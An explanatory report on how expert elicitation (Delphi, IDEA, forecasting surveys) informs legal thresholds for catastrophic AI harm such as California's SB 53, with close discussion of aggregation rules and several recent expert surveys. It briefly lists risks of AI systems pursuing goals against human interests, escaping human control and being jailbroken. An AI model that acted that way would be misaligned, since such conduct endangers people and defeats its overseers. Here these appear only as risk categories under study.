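# Expert judgement about AI catastrophes and how regulators use it to define harm

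## What expert elicitation is and where it enters a legal definition of harm

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for drawing estimates, and the reasons behind them, from specialists when data are missing. Nuclear safety analysts, conservation biologists and intelligence agencies all use it. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan describes it as a search for carefully reasoned judgements about an uncertain quantity, often in the form of probabilities, and warns against treating it as a low-cost replacement for research. Laws on advanced AI have created a new use for it because they define the harm they guard against in numbers, and there are not yet any data from an AI catastrophe of that size. Lawmakers have to rely on judgement when they choose the numbers, as do regulators when they later decide which models and events fall under them.

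### The parts of a definition

SB 53 is California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. The definition excludes harm from information that was already publicly available.

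The words "in a single incident" matter as much as the damage figures, because sixty deaths in sixty unrelated poisonings would not meet the threshold.

The next element is the route to the damage, here a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The meaning of any probability attached to the list of routes depends on how many it includes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American rocket launches. The industry once had three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later moved to one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. If a legislature adds a route to a combined limit like this without raising the limit, it makes the rule stricter, even if it didn't intend to.

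Defining the link between a harm and the model is harder. Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which the model caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Koessler and colleagues think that test alone would include too many harms, because a general-purpose technology contributes a little to many events. They suggest limiting a threshold to direct effects, which would include an attack by a malicious user but not the hardship of workers displaced by AI. For harms that already happen without AI, such as cyberattacks, the relevant measure is uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the damage done, that is due to AI help. Uplift has to be measured against a baseline, and it is unclear whether that should be a world with no AI or one that already has competitors' models in it. If each company included its rivals' expected systems in the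 baseline, each could justify behaving recklessly on the assumption that the others will.

The last part of the definition is what it excludes. Some exclusions are explicit, such as the one for public information. A time limit can also exclude harms, though this is easier to miss. A twelve-month window suits a company's yearly planning, but a group may need several years to develop a biological weapon, and its attack would then fall outside the window.

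### Three questions of fact and one of value

Specialists can help with a definition like this by judging which scenarios are plausible, where a scenario is a described chain of events leading from an AI capability or failure to a harm. They can also estimate how likely each scenario is and how bad it would be, and judge which models could cause it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes scenarios as pathways from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts with an actor, a target and a means of attack, and breaks the attack into steps. It then multiplies how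 often someone starts the attack by the probability that all the steps succeed and by the harm if they do.

When a legal definition of harm is based on single incidents, a lawyer needs separate figures for the frequency and size of losses, not just their product. Suppose four groups a year attack a payment system, each has a 2% chance of getting through every step, and a successful attack causes $1.5 billion in damage. Expected damage is 4 × 0.02 × $1.5 billion, or $120 million a year, far below a $1 billion threshold. But the same figures imply 0.08 incidents a year above the threshold, or one every twelve or thirteen years.

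Lawmakers have to decide how much risk is too much, which is a different kind of question from how large the risk is. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, restrict elicitation to scientific questions and exclude value judgements. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, also separate estimating a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable. That decision requires weighing harms against benefits and choosing how much money and delay to accept for prevention, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Existing regulators disagree widely. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and jurisdictions. Better accident data would probably not close this 100,000-fold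 gap.

Whether a legal definition of harm should set the threshold at 50 deaths or 500 is a value choice, but experts can inform it. A legislature should ask them which scenarios a threshold of 500 would exclude.

### Harm, risk and capability thresholds

People in this field use the word "threshold" for several things. A harm threshold is an amount of damage at which a legal definition applies, such as 50 deaths. A risk threshold is the probability of a given harm above which a risk is unacceptable. American aviation has a well-known one: a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers duties because someone thinks it would raise the risk too far, for example the ability to guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. (The EU AI Act also uses a compute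 threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training, as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.)

So our simplified definition contains a harm threshold of 50 deaths but no risk threshold. A regulator still has to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 50 deaths is enough to act on.

Koessler and colleagues propose setting the acceptable risk first, then modelling how an AI's abilities could lead to harm, and finally setting the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would cross the limit. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds in daily decisions, because testers can measure what a model does far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. In practice, companies have mostly skipped the early steps. Murray and colleagues observed in December 2025 that the safety frameworks of frontier developers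 set thresholds for capabilities but not for the risks themselves. Each capability threshold presumably reflects someone's view of the risk, but outsiders cannot check it because nobody wrote down a probability.

### Near-term and longer-term scenarios, and who knows what

A scenario is near-term if it needs only abilities that models have already shown, and longer-term if it needs any that they have not. In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought that AI might already be making cybercriminals more productive, placed help with biological weapons among the risks from future systems, and called escape from human control more speculative. Such a classification can go out of date, so anyone who uses it later has to check each ability again.

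For a near-term scenario, experts can start from incidents and test results and adjust. For a longer-term one, it is usually better to ask a conditional question. Murray and colleagues describe work in which Righetti and Halstead ask how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. A specialist in epidemics can answer that without any opinion about the pace of AI, and other people can forecast whether and when AI will have that effect.

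The need to divide the work follows from what each profession knows.

- National security specialists study who wants to attack, how many such groups there are, and what money and skill they have. Governments hold intelligence on this that companies lack. The same specialists may know little about an unreleased model, and secrecy can prevent them from showing a panel their evidence.
- Infrastructure specialists know how a failure spreads, for instance from a power station to the hospitals and water pumps that depend on it. Chin cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that in complex, tightly coupled systems small faults can combine into a disaster even while each part seems to work. Knowing how a grid fails does not tell anyone whether an attacker will try, or how much time AI would save him.
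- Election security specialists know how attackers go after voter rolls, vote counting and the public's trust in a result. Their scenarios fit badly into a definition written in deaths and dollars, since lost trust has no agreed unit.
- AI evaluators know what models do under test. Test results omit the attacker's behaviour, the particular target and much of the path to real damage.

Few people are experts in both AI development and a domain where AI poses risks. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) listed this among the main limits of elicitation, along with the overall scarcity of experts and the cost of the procedures. Some wanted to test language models as substitutes for experts, but others worried that the approach was new and lacked empirical support. Recruitment rules can also skew a panel's expertise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial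 Intelligence* (2026), a study with 272 participants, admitted people based on their experience or research in AI and its governance, which does not ensure that a member knows much about pathogens or power grids.

*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* raises the possibility that some topics have no experts who know enough to make informed predictions. Longer-term AI scenarios are an obvious candidate. Splitting a scenario into steps helps only with the steps that someone understands.

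### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, the best-known way to question a panel of experts, was developed at RAND, an American research organisation, during the Cold War. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published the first experiment in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further rounds of questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

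In this procedure, each expert answers a questionnaire alone. The organisers send back a statistical summary of the answers, with reasons but without names, and everyone answers again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer lies outside the middle half of the group has to defend it or reconsider. The result is a statistic, such as the median, and no one has to sign a joint text.

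Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of rank and forceful personalities, and it lets people change their minds without losing face. Written rounds also avoid the digressions of a meeting and reduce the tendency to join an early majority.

Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that answers usually converge strongly from round to round, but they may not converge on the truth. Nobody could check the bomb estimate, and requiring only outliers to explain their answers puts pressure on dissenters, including those who happen to be right. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended more rigorous questionnaire methods instead.

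### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol, a later variant of Delphi, answers part of that criticism. Its developers began with Australian biosecurity decisions, then tested the whole procedure in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency launched in 2011, where forecasts were checked against real events. The name stands for four steps, which Hemming and colleagues describe in detail.

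1. Investigate. Experts clarify the question, look for evidence and answer in private. They give the lowest plausible value first, then the highest, then a best guess. This order makes them think about extremes before they anchor on a favourite number. If the question concerns a quantity, such as damage in dollars, they also state how confident they are that the truth lies between their bounds, a format that reduces overconfidence. For the probability of a single event the protocol omits this last question, because people struggle to give a probability of a probability.
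2. Discuss. Everyone sees everyone's estimates under codenames. A facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower, and looks for places where two experts have read the same words differently. The group does not seek consensus, which guards against groupthink. Organisers hold back their own background material until this stage, since experts anchor even on irrelevant figures.
3. Estimate. Each expert answers again, in private.
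4. Aggregate. The analyst combines the second answers by a mathematical rule.

Before the discussion, the analyst converts all the ranges for a quantity to the same confidence level. If B is the best guess, L and U the lowest and highest values, C the expert's stated confidence and S the common level, the new bounds are B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C. Suppose an expert estimates the damage from an attack at $600 million, between $300 million and $960 million, with 60% confidence. At a common level of 80%, the range becomes $200 million to $1.08 billion. The adjusted range now extends past a $1 billion harm threshold, so the expert should have the chance to say whether it still reflects her beliefs.

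According to the guide, age, publications and reputation are poor predictors of good judgement. The best predictor is past accuracy on closely related questions, but this is rarely available. Hemming and colleagues therefore recommend a varied group of about 10 to 20 people, although accuracy improves only slightly beyond 6 to 12. They also advise against asking more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. AI risk models can require more. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) needed 50 estimates from each expert for one ransomware model. In national security, *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* used IDEA with 33 participants to score emerging issues.

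In one example from the guide, discussion made a group's estimate more accurate. Experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at a site on the Great Barrier Reef. All but one said 0.5 or less, but the remaining estimate was so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers, including the one who had given the high estimate, and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

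Divers can check estimates of starfish numbers by counting, and the tournament questions typically resolved within a year. Researchers can use such results to measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about four in five of the events they put at 80% will occur. A panel on AI catastrophe has no such record, and the nearest substitute is to test its members on related questions with known answers.

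### Combining the answers

In an invented example, five experts estimate the probability of a scenario over some period at 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. A regulator has decided to act if the panel's figure is above 10%.

| Rule | Result | Above 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 11.5% | Yes |
| Median | 5% | No |
| Geometric mean | about 4.6% | No |
| Average of log-odds | about 5% | No |

The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five numbers. To get the log-odds average, the analyst converts each probability p into ln(p/(1 − p)), averages the results and converts that average back into a probability. This spreads out the small probabilities, so the difference between 0.5% and 2% noticeably affects the result. Whether the regulator acts therefore depends on which averaging method the analyst uses, even though the evidence is the same.

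The IDEA protocol prescribes no particular rule for combining estimates, as Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) stress in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. Hemming and colleagues favour the arithmetic mean for its simplicity, but it is sensitive to outliers. Without the fifth expert the mean would be about 4.4%, and with her estimate given three-quarters of the weight of each of the others it would be exactly 10%. The median doesn't depend on how far her estimate is from the rest, which is an advantage unless hers is the closest to the truth. Earlier research cited by Hanea and colleagues found that averaging log-odds did better than other standard rules.

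The mean still has some merit for catastrophes. If the regulator thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the probability of the event is the mean, 11.5%. Much of that probability comes from the one-in-five chance that the most worried expert is right, which is lost if the regulator uses the median. If it seems more likely that she gave 40% because she misread the question, the regulator can ask her about it. A Delphi organiser would do so anyway, since 40% lies outside the middle half of the group's estimates. If she then lowered her estimate to 10%, the mean would drop to 5.5%, and the regulator would want to know whether an argument or group pressure had changed her mind.

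Some more refined rules for combining forecasts would be dangerous here. Averages of well-calibrated forecasts tend not to be extreme enough, so statisticians sometimes "extremise" them by pushing them towards 0 or 1. Hanea and colleagues did this with a curve whose strength they tuned on psychology findings that other researchers had already tried to replicate. Applied to our panel, the same curve would turn 11.5% into about 0.02%, or one in 4,000. Nobody can tune it properly for catastrophes, because tuning needs known outcomes. Weighting experts by past accuracy also needs known outcomes, and it takes many more test questions when experts estimate probabilities than when they estimate quantities.

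The regulator can at least choose the rule before seeing the answers, so that nobody can pick it for its result. Hemming and colleagues also advise publishing each expert's second-round estimate beside the aggregate. Readers would then see that four of the five experts put the scenario at 10% or lower, and that a single estimate of 40% raises the mean above the threshold.

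## Two broad expert surveys: the Delphi study of 24 AI risks and the survey on thresholds

Large surveys can give a regulator a view across many AI risks at once. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study published in June 2026, a team led from MIT asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do by 2030. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, surveyed in autumn 2024, on what thresholds for advanced AI should look like and who should set them.

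### How the Delphi study worked

The Delphi study's 24 risks are the categories of the AI Risk Repository, an MIT catalogue of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They range from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Participants rated only the categories in which they said they had expertise, so the number of raters varies widely. Lack of transparency in AI systems had 163 raters, weapons and cyberattacks had 84, and environmental harm had only 34. On average, participants claimed expertise in more than eight categories, which seems high.

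For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. One panellist put 70 points on "substantial" harm from discrimination by AI systems and 30 on "severe" harm. This is better than asking for a single best guess because every expert has to say how much weight they give to the worst outcome.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The researchers described those efforts vaguely because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor people.

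The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the experts saw histograms of the group's answers and each other's anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings. In all, 214 people (79%) finished all three rounds. The later questionnaires came filled in with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but presumably also made it easier to keep a rating than to rethink it.

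### What the panel estimated

Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses over the five years to late 2030. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
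|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the mean might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, but not how wrong the experts might be. Even so, the interval for false information extends below 10%. The order of the five risks also means little because their average severity scores all lie between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5.

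With pragmatic mitigations, every estimate fell. The first three risks in the table stayed above 10%, as did environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 dropped below 5%. The largest reductions, of eight to ten points, were for risks that had started high, including AI systems that act against human goals, which fell to 9%. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, or the estimates may have had more room to fall, and the researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two explanations. One panellist suspected that people were moving their answers by round numbers, such as 5 or 10 points, and asked how much bias this introduced.

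The scenario was also vague. One expert could have imagined compulsory licensing and another a voluntary code when rating "pragmatic mitigations", so the 12% for weapons and cyberattacks is not an estimate of what any particular law would achieve.

### Sectors and responsibilities

The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 economic sectors were to each risk. They rated information (which includes telecommunications and data processing), finance and national security as the most vulnerable. They saw finance as especially vulnerable to fraud, and national security to dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks.

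These results are of limited use to anyone responsible for infrastructure or elections. The categories follow a North American industry classification, in which "national security" means the armed forces. Power and water companies share a category with shops and transport firms, so an energy regulator cannot tell from that category's rating how exposed the grid is. Election offices have no separate category and presumably count as public administration.

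Civil society organisations are grouped with hotels and restaurants, and the panel rated this group fairly low. One expert objected, citing a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed the personal data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

The panel gave most responsibility for dealing with the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It saw users and the general public as the most vulnerable. One panellist, however, rated regulators as minimally responsible for addressing fraud, arguing that nobody blames judges for the crimes that come before them. The researchers think that disagreements about responsibility are largely normative, so more data would not settle them.

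### How the severity scale shaped the figures

The researchers wanted one severity rating per risk across ten kinds of harm, so they needed a scale that put deaths, money and political damage side by side. Three of its ten columns looked roughly like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No impact or slight irregularities |
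| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

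The gap between $10 billion and $100 billion comes from the pilot. The researchers first set the floor for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion and tested the questionnaire on six experts, who thought this too low. Some risks, such as cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. The team raised the floor to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion. A $50 billion loss therefore fits no level, and an expert who expected one had to round up or down. One participant asked which level to choose and evidently had to guess.

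Raising the floor probably lowered the estimates, since some outcomes no longer counted as catastrophic, but the original problem remained. In several comments, panellists treated the new floor as $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over five years. One panellist argued that, on that reading, the cyberattacks that already involve AI cause damage far above the floor. Anyone who accepts this should put the probability of a catastrophe close to 100%. The panel's mean was 21.0%, so most of the others must have disagreed about the facts or had something else in mind, such as a single enormous attack.

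SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, while the Delphi scale has no such restriction, so thousands of small frauds can add up to a catastrophe on it. The two also differ in the size of harm they cover. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths falls within the Delphi scale's "substantial" level, and its $1 billion threshold falls within the "severe" level. The published percentages for catastrophic harm therefore do not give the likelihood of harm as SB 53 defines it. A legislature that wanted that estimate would need to ask experts again using its own thresholds.

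The scale also leaves open whether to count all the damage or only the extra damage due to AI. One expert gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. If the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance would not cover, it is unclear whether the formula is responsible for all of those deaths. Researchers face the same baseline problem when they measure uplift.

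Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, they would lose $100 billion in wages. That loss would count as catastrophic even if the economy as a whole gained.

Comparing deaths with political harms poses a different difficulty, because no market or mortality table shows how they compare. The scale puts a global collapse of democracy on the same level as a million deaths, though the researchers concede that authoritarian lock-in, meaning authoritarian rule that people can no longer undo, might be closer to 100 million. Election interference counts as "minor", the same level as non-fatal injuries. These equivalences are disputable value judgements, and they were already in the questionnaire when the experts began to estimate. The 18.0% for power centralisation and the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks may describe very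 different kinds of disaster.

The researchers left AI welfare, one of the 24 risks, out of their charts because none of the ten columns covered harm to AI systems and several experts said their ratings mainly reflected confusion about the question.

The headline figure of 18 risks depends on the 10% line. The researchers call this line a descriptive reference level for comparing the 24 estimates, and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. A line at 13% would have excluded false information, one of the five risks with the highest average severity.

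### Why the 18 figures cannot be added

Adding up eighteen risks at 10% each gives 180%, which is impossible for a probability. Treating the risks as independent gives a more plausible-looking answer. The chance of avoiding all 18 catastrophes would be 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one would be about 85%.

But the risks are not independent. If an AI system helped someone carry out a catastrophic attack with a biological weapon, that one event would count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competitive dynamics, the race between developers or states, is mainly a cause of other harms. If catastrophes in the other categories only ever happened together with one from dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%, which is the figure for dangerous capabilities and the highest for any category.

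So the panel's numbers are compatible with any overall probability from 21.5% to 100%. Even calculating this range means treating the numbers as one person's beliefs, although a different group rated each risk. The researchers did not ask for a joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

### Whether other industries would call such risks intolerable

The researchers argue that under many risk-governance frameworks a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" and would probably trigger mandatory safeguards. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says "most established" frameworks instead of "many". The evidence for either version is thin, since the paper supports the claim by citing only two American dam-safety guidelines, from the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers.

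The claim nevertheless holds up well for mass deaths. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. The most lenient limit that Koessler and colleagues found in other industries was one in a million a year, for an accident with 1,000 deaths. Even if only a thousandth of the panel's 10% concerned outcomes with a million deaths, and the rest concerned money and politics, the yearly chance of such a disaster would still be about two in 100,000. That is twenty times the limit, for a disaster a thousand times as large. An expert would have to think the panel's estimate was far too high to call the risk acceptable by those standards.

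The argument is much weaker for the other harms at the catastrophic level. A limit on deaths from a dam failure or a plane crash has no obvious equivalent for inequality, or for financial losses spread across the world. If fraud and cybercrime already cost more than $20 billion a year, societies already tolerate losses of that size, though unhappily. A regulator can also order a dam's owner to strengthen it, but "competitive dynamics" have no comparable owner.

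The estimates also differ in kind. Dam engineers can check their models against records of past dam failures, while the researchers describe the Delphi percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. A regulator could reasonably investigate a risk on the basis of these percentages, but it would need more evidence before finding that the risk exceeds a legal limit.

### The choice of specialists

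People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer a long survey about its dangers. The team invited people from a database of conference attendees and authors, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached people through professional networks and let anyone nominate themselves through a form. Of the 826 experts it invited through the first two channels, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

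Asking people to rate only their own fields could raise the numbers further, since many probably chose their field because they thought it important. The researchers mention both possibilities but could not measure either, because they had no ratings from the people who did not take part.

Among participants who named their employer, 12 worked for governments and nine for frontier AI companies, so few panellists were likely to have seen classified intelligence or unreleased models. About 79% of those who gave a region came from North America or Europe. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, but the researchers say it did not influence the results.

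The researchers chose specialists because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They acknowledge that this may have made the estimates less well calibrated, since superforecasters tend to give much lower probabilities for extreme outcomes. Specialists are a reasonable choice for ranking risks, but a poor one when a regulator wants to know whether a particular probability is above or below 10%.

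The ranking has its own weakness, because a different set of experts rated each risk. If people who study environmental harm are generally gloomier than people who study privacy, environmental harm will rank too high. One question partly avoids this problem, because all the experts saw all 24 risks and could choose the three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralisation second, with 23.5%, so both stay near the top when specialists in other fields are included. Overreliance on AI ranked less consistently, coming eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. There is therefore better support for placing weapons and cyberattacks among the leading risks than for the figure of 21.0%.

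That figure is also an arithmetic mean, and the researchers found that experts disagreed most about how many points to give catastrophic outcomes. The data are public, so a regulator could calculate the medians to see how much the figure depends on a worried minority.

### The 2024 survey on thresholds

The second survey ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024. Governments and companies had discussed thresholds for advanced AI at a summit in Seoul earlier that year, but few people had worked out what the thresholds should be. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts, most of them from a network run by OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The 166 who took part rated their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, and 116 people completed the survey. Forty-five people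 took part in a public consultation on the OECD.AI website, which had six open questions.

Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.56). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). They also wanted separate risk thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

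Respondents disagreed most about training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They agreed that nobody should use it alone to decide whether a system is too dangerous (1.20), but differed over whether to have compute thresholds at all. Participants from outside the private sector tended to favour thresholds as a way to pick out models for closer scrutiny (0.79), while those from companies leaned slightly against them (−0.17). Similar arguments came up in the consultation, where supporters liked that compute is objective and can be measured before a model is released, and critics replied that developers can game it and that more efficient training methods will soon make any fixed threshold obsolete.

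Respondents had no clear preference about where a risk threshold should come from. Expert opinion (0.63), limits in other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) scored almost the same. Respondents agreed somewhat more strongly that limits from other industries might not suit AI (0.82), which is a reason for caution about the "intolerable" argument. The expert opinion option meant surveying experts about how much risk is acceptable, which is the kind of value judgement that the IDEA protocol keeps out of elicitation.

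The group also took no position on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release. The statement that it should not, because risk estimates are too unreliable, had an average score of exactly zero. The group gave much more support to the milder response of having the company examine the system further before deploying it (1.49).

On who should set thresholds, only one of the five options found favour.

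| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Respondents wanted input from academic and research institutions most (1.43) and from the general public least (0.66). Some doubted that the public knows enough about the technology to contribute. The respondents came in fairly even numbers from academia, government, business and civil society, so the winning option would give seats to people like them. A survey of the public might have produced a different order.

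The questionnaire also had no question about whether thresholds are a suitable way to govern AI, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied that they are. Some participants commented that they doubted this.

OECD.AI staff helped write the white paper on the survey, published in August 2025. It presents the findings as evidence for policy discussions but mentions no law, threshold or OECD recommendation based on them. The EU had already put its compute threshold into the AI Act before the survey began. An American executive order had set a higher threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but was no longer in force by the time the results came out.

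The survey could not have provided a harm threshold, because none of its 98 statements included a number of deaths, a sum of money or a probability. Respondents agreed that thresholds should be justified (1.42), with explicit arguments for why a system above them would pose severe risks, but a legislature choosing between 50 deaths and 500 would have had to find those arguments elsewhere.

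## National security experts and forecasters on an AI-assisted epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, estimates how AI would change the probability of a single harm defined in advance. The institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached certain levels of ability.

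### The panel and its answers

The specialists came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Twenty-seven of the 46 claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute does not list intelligence agencies among the places it recruited from, so the panel probably knew more about how hard it is to make a pathogen than about how many groups want to. The institute invited about 1,500 experts and warned them that the survey could take 5 to 15 hours. About 3% finished it, so self-selection is a bigger concern than in the Delphi study.

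The median specialist gave these answers:

| Condition | Probability of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The superforecasters also expected AI abilities like these to raise the risk, by similar amounts.

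Oddly, the third figure is lower than the second. A world where half of all non-experts could make influenza should be more dangerous than one where a chatbot had done well on a test. With 46 people, the difference may be noise. The specialists may also have struggled to distinguish between so many scenarios, in which case the two figures mean little more than "several times the baseline".

The last row combines three safeguards. AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse). Frontier models would have to be proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them. Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would cut the added risk from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, so a legislature that adopted only the screening rule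 could not claim the whole reduction. In its report on the study, TIME compared the 0.4% with the 1.5%, but the specialists gave the 0.4% for the influenza scenario.

### Tying a harm to a test

A regulator can do little with a forecast of 0.3% that has no condition attached. The 1.5% forecast is more useful because testers can check its condition. Before a new model is released, they can score it on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well it troubleshoots virology experiments.

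A legislature might decide that AI should add no more than half a percentage point to the yearly probability of such an epidemic. By the median specialist's estimates, AI that matches the best virologists adds 1.2 points, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The capability threshold would have to be below that level of ability, or safeguards would have to be in place before any model reached it.

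A baseline forecast also depends on how fast AI progresses. In an invented example, a forecaster puts the chance that AI will reach the test score in time at 5%. She puts the probability of the epidemic at 1.5% if it does and 0.24% if it does not. Her overall forecast is 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24%, or about 0.3%. If AI reaches the score early, her overall forecast of 0.3% is out of date, but the regulator can still use her 1.5% estimate.

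The skill that the test measures may not account for all of the added 1.2 points. The question was conditional on AI matching the virologists by early 2026. If that happened, AI would probably be better at many other things too, and the specialists may have included those improvements in their estimates.

The harm in the institute's question also differs from the one in SB 53. An attack that killed 60 people would meet the law's threshold but not the institute's, and the institute's question covers epidemics in which AI plays no part.

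### A capability that arrived early

The Forecasting Research Institute collected the forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Most of the panel thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was already testing models, and by April 2025 its results showed that OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team, more than five years earlier than most of the panel expected. The institute thinks models had probably also gained another of the listed abilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

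A forecast from such a panel that an ability will arrive in the 2030s is therefore only weak evidence that it won't arrive next year. A rule triggered by a test result would apply as soon as a model passed the test, avoiding the risk that a fixed start date comes years too late.

The timing error casts some doubt on the specialists' conditional answers, because people who expected the score in the 2030s probably imagined a generally more capable AI than o3 when they answered. It does not show that the specialists misjudged the danger, since someone can know what it takes to start an epidemic without following the progress of chatbots.

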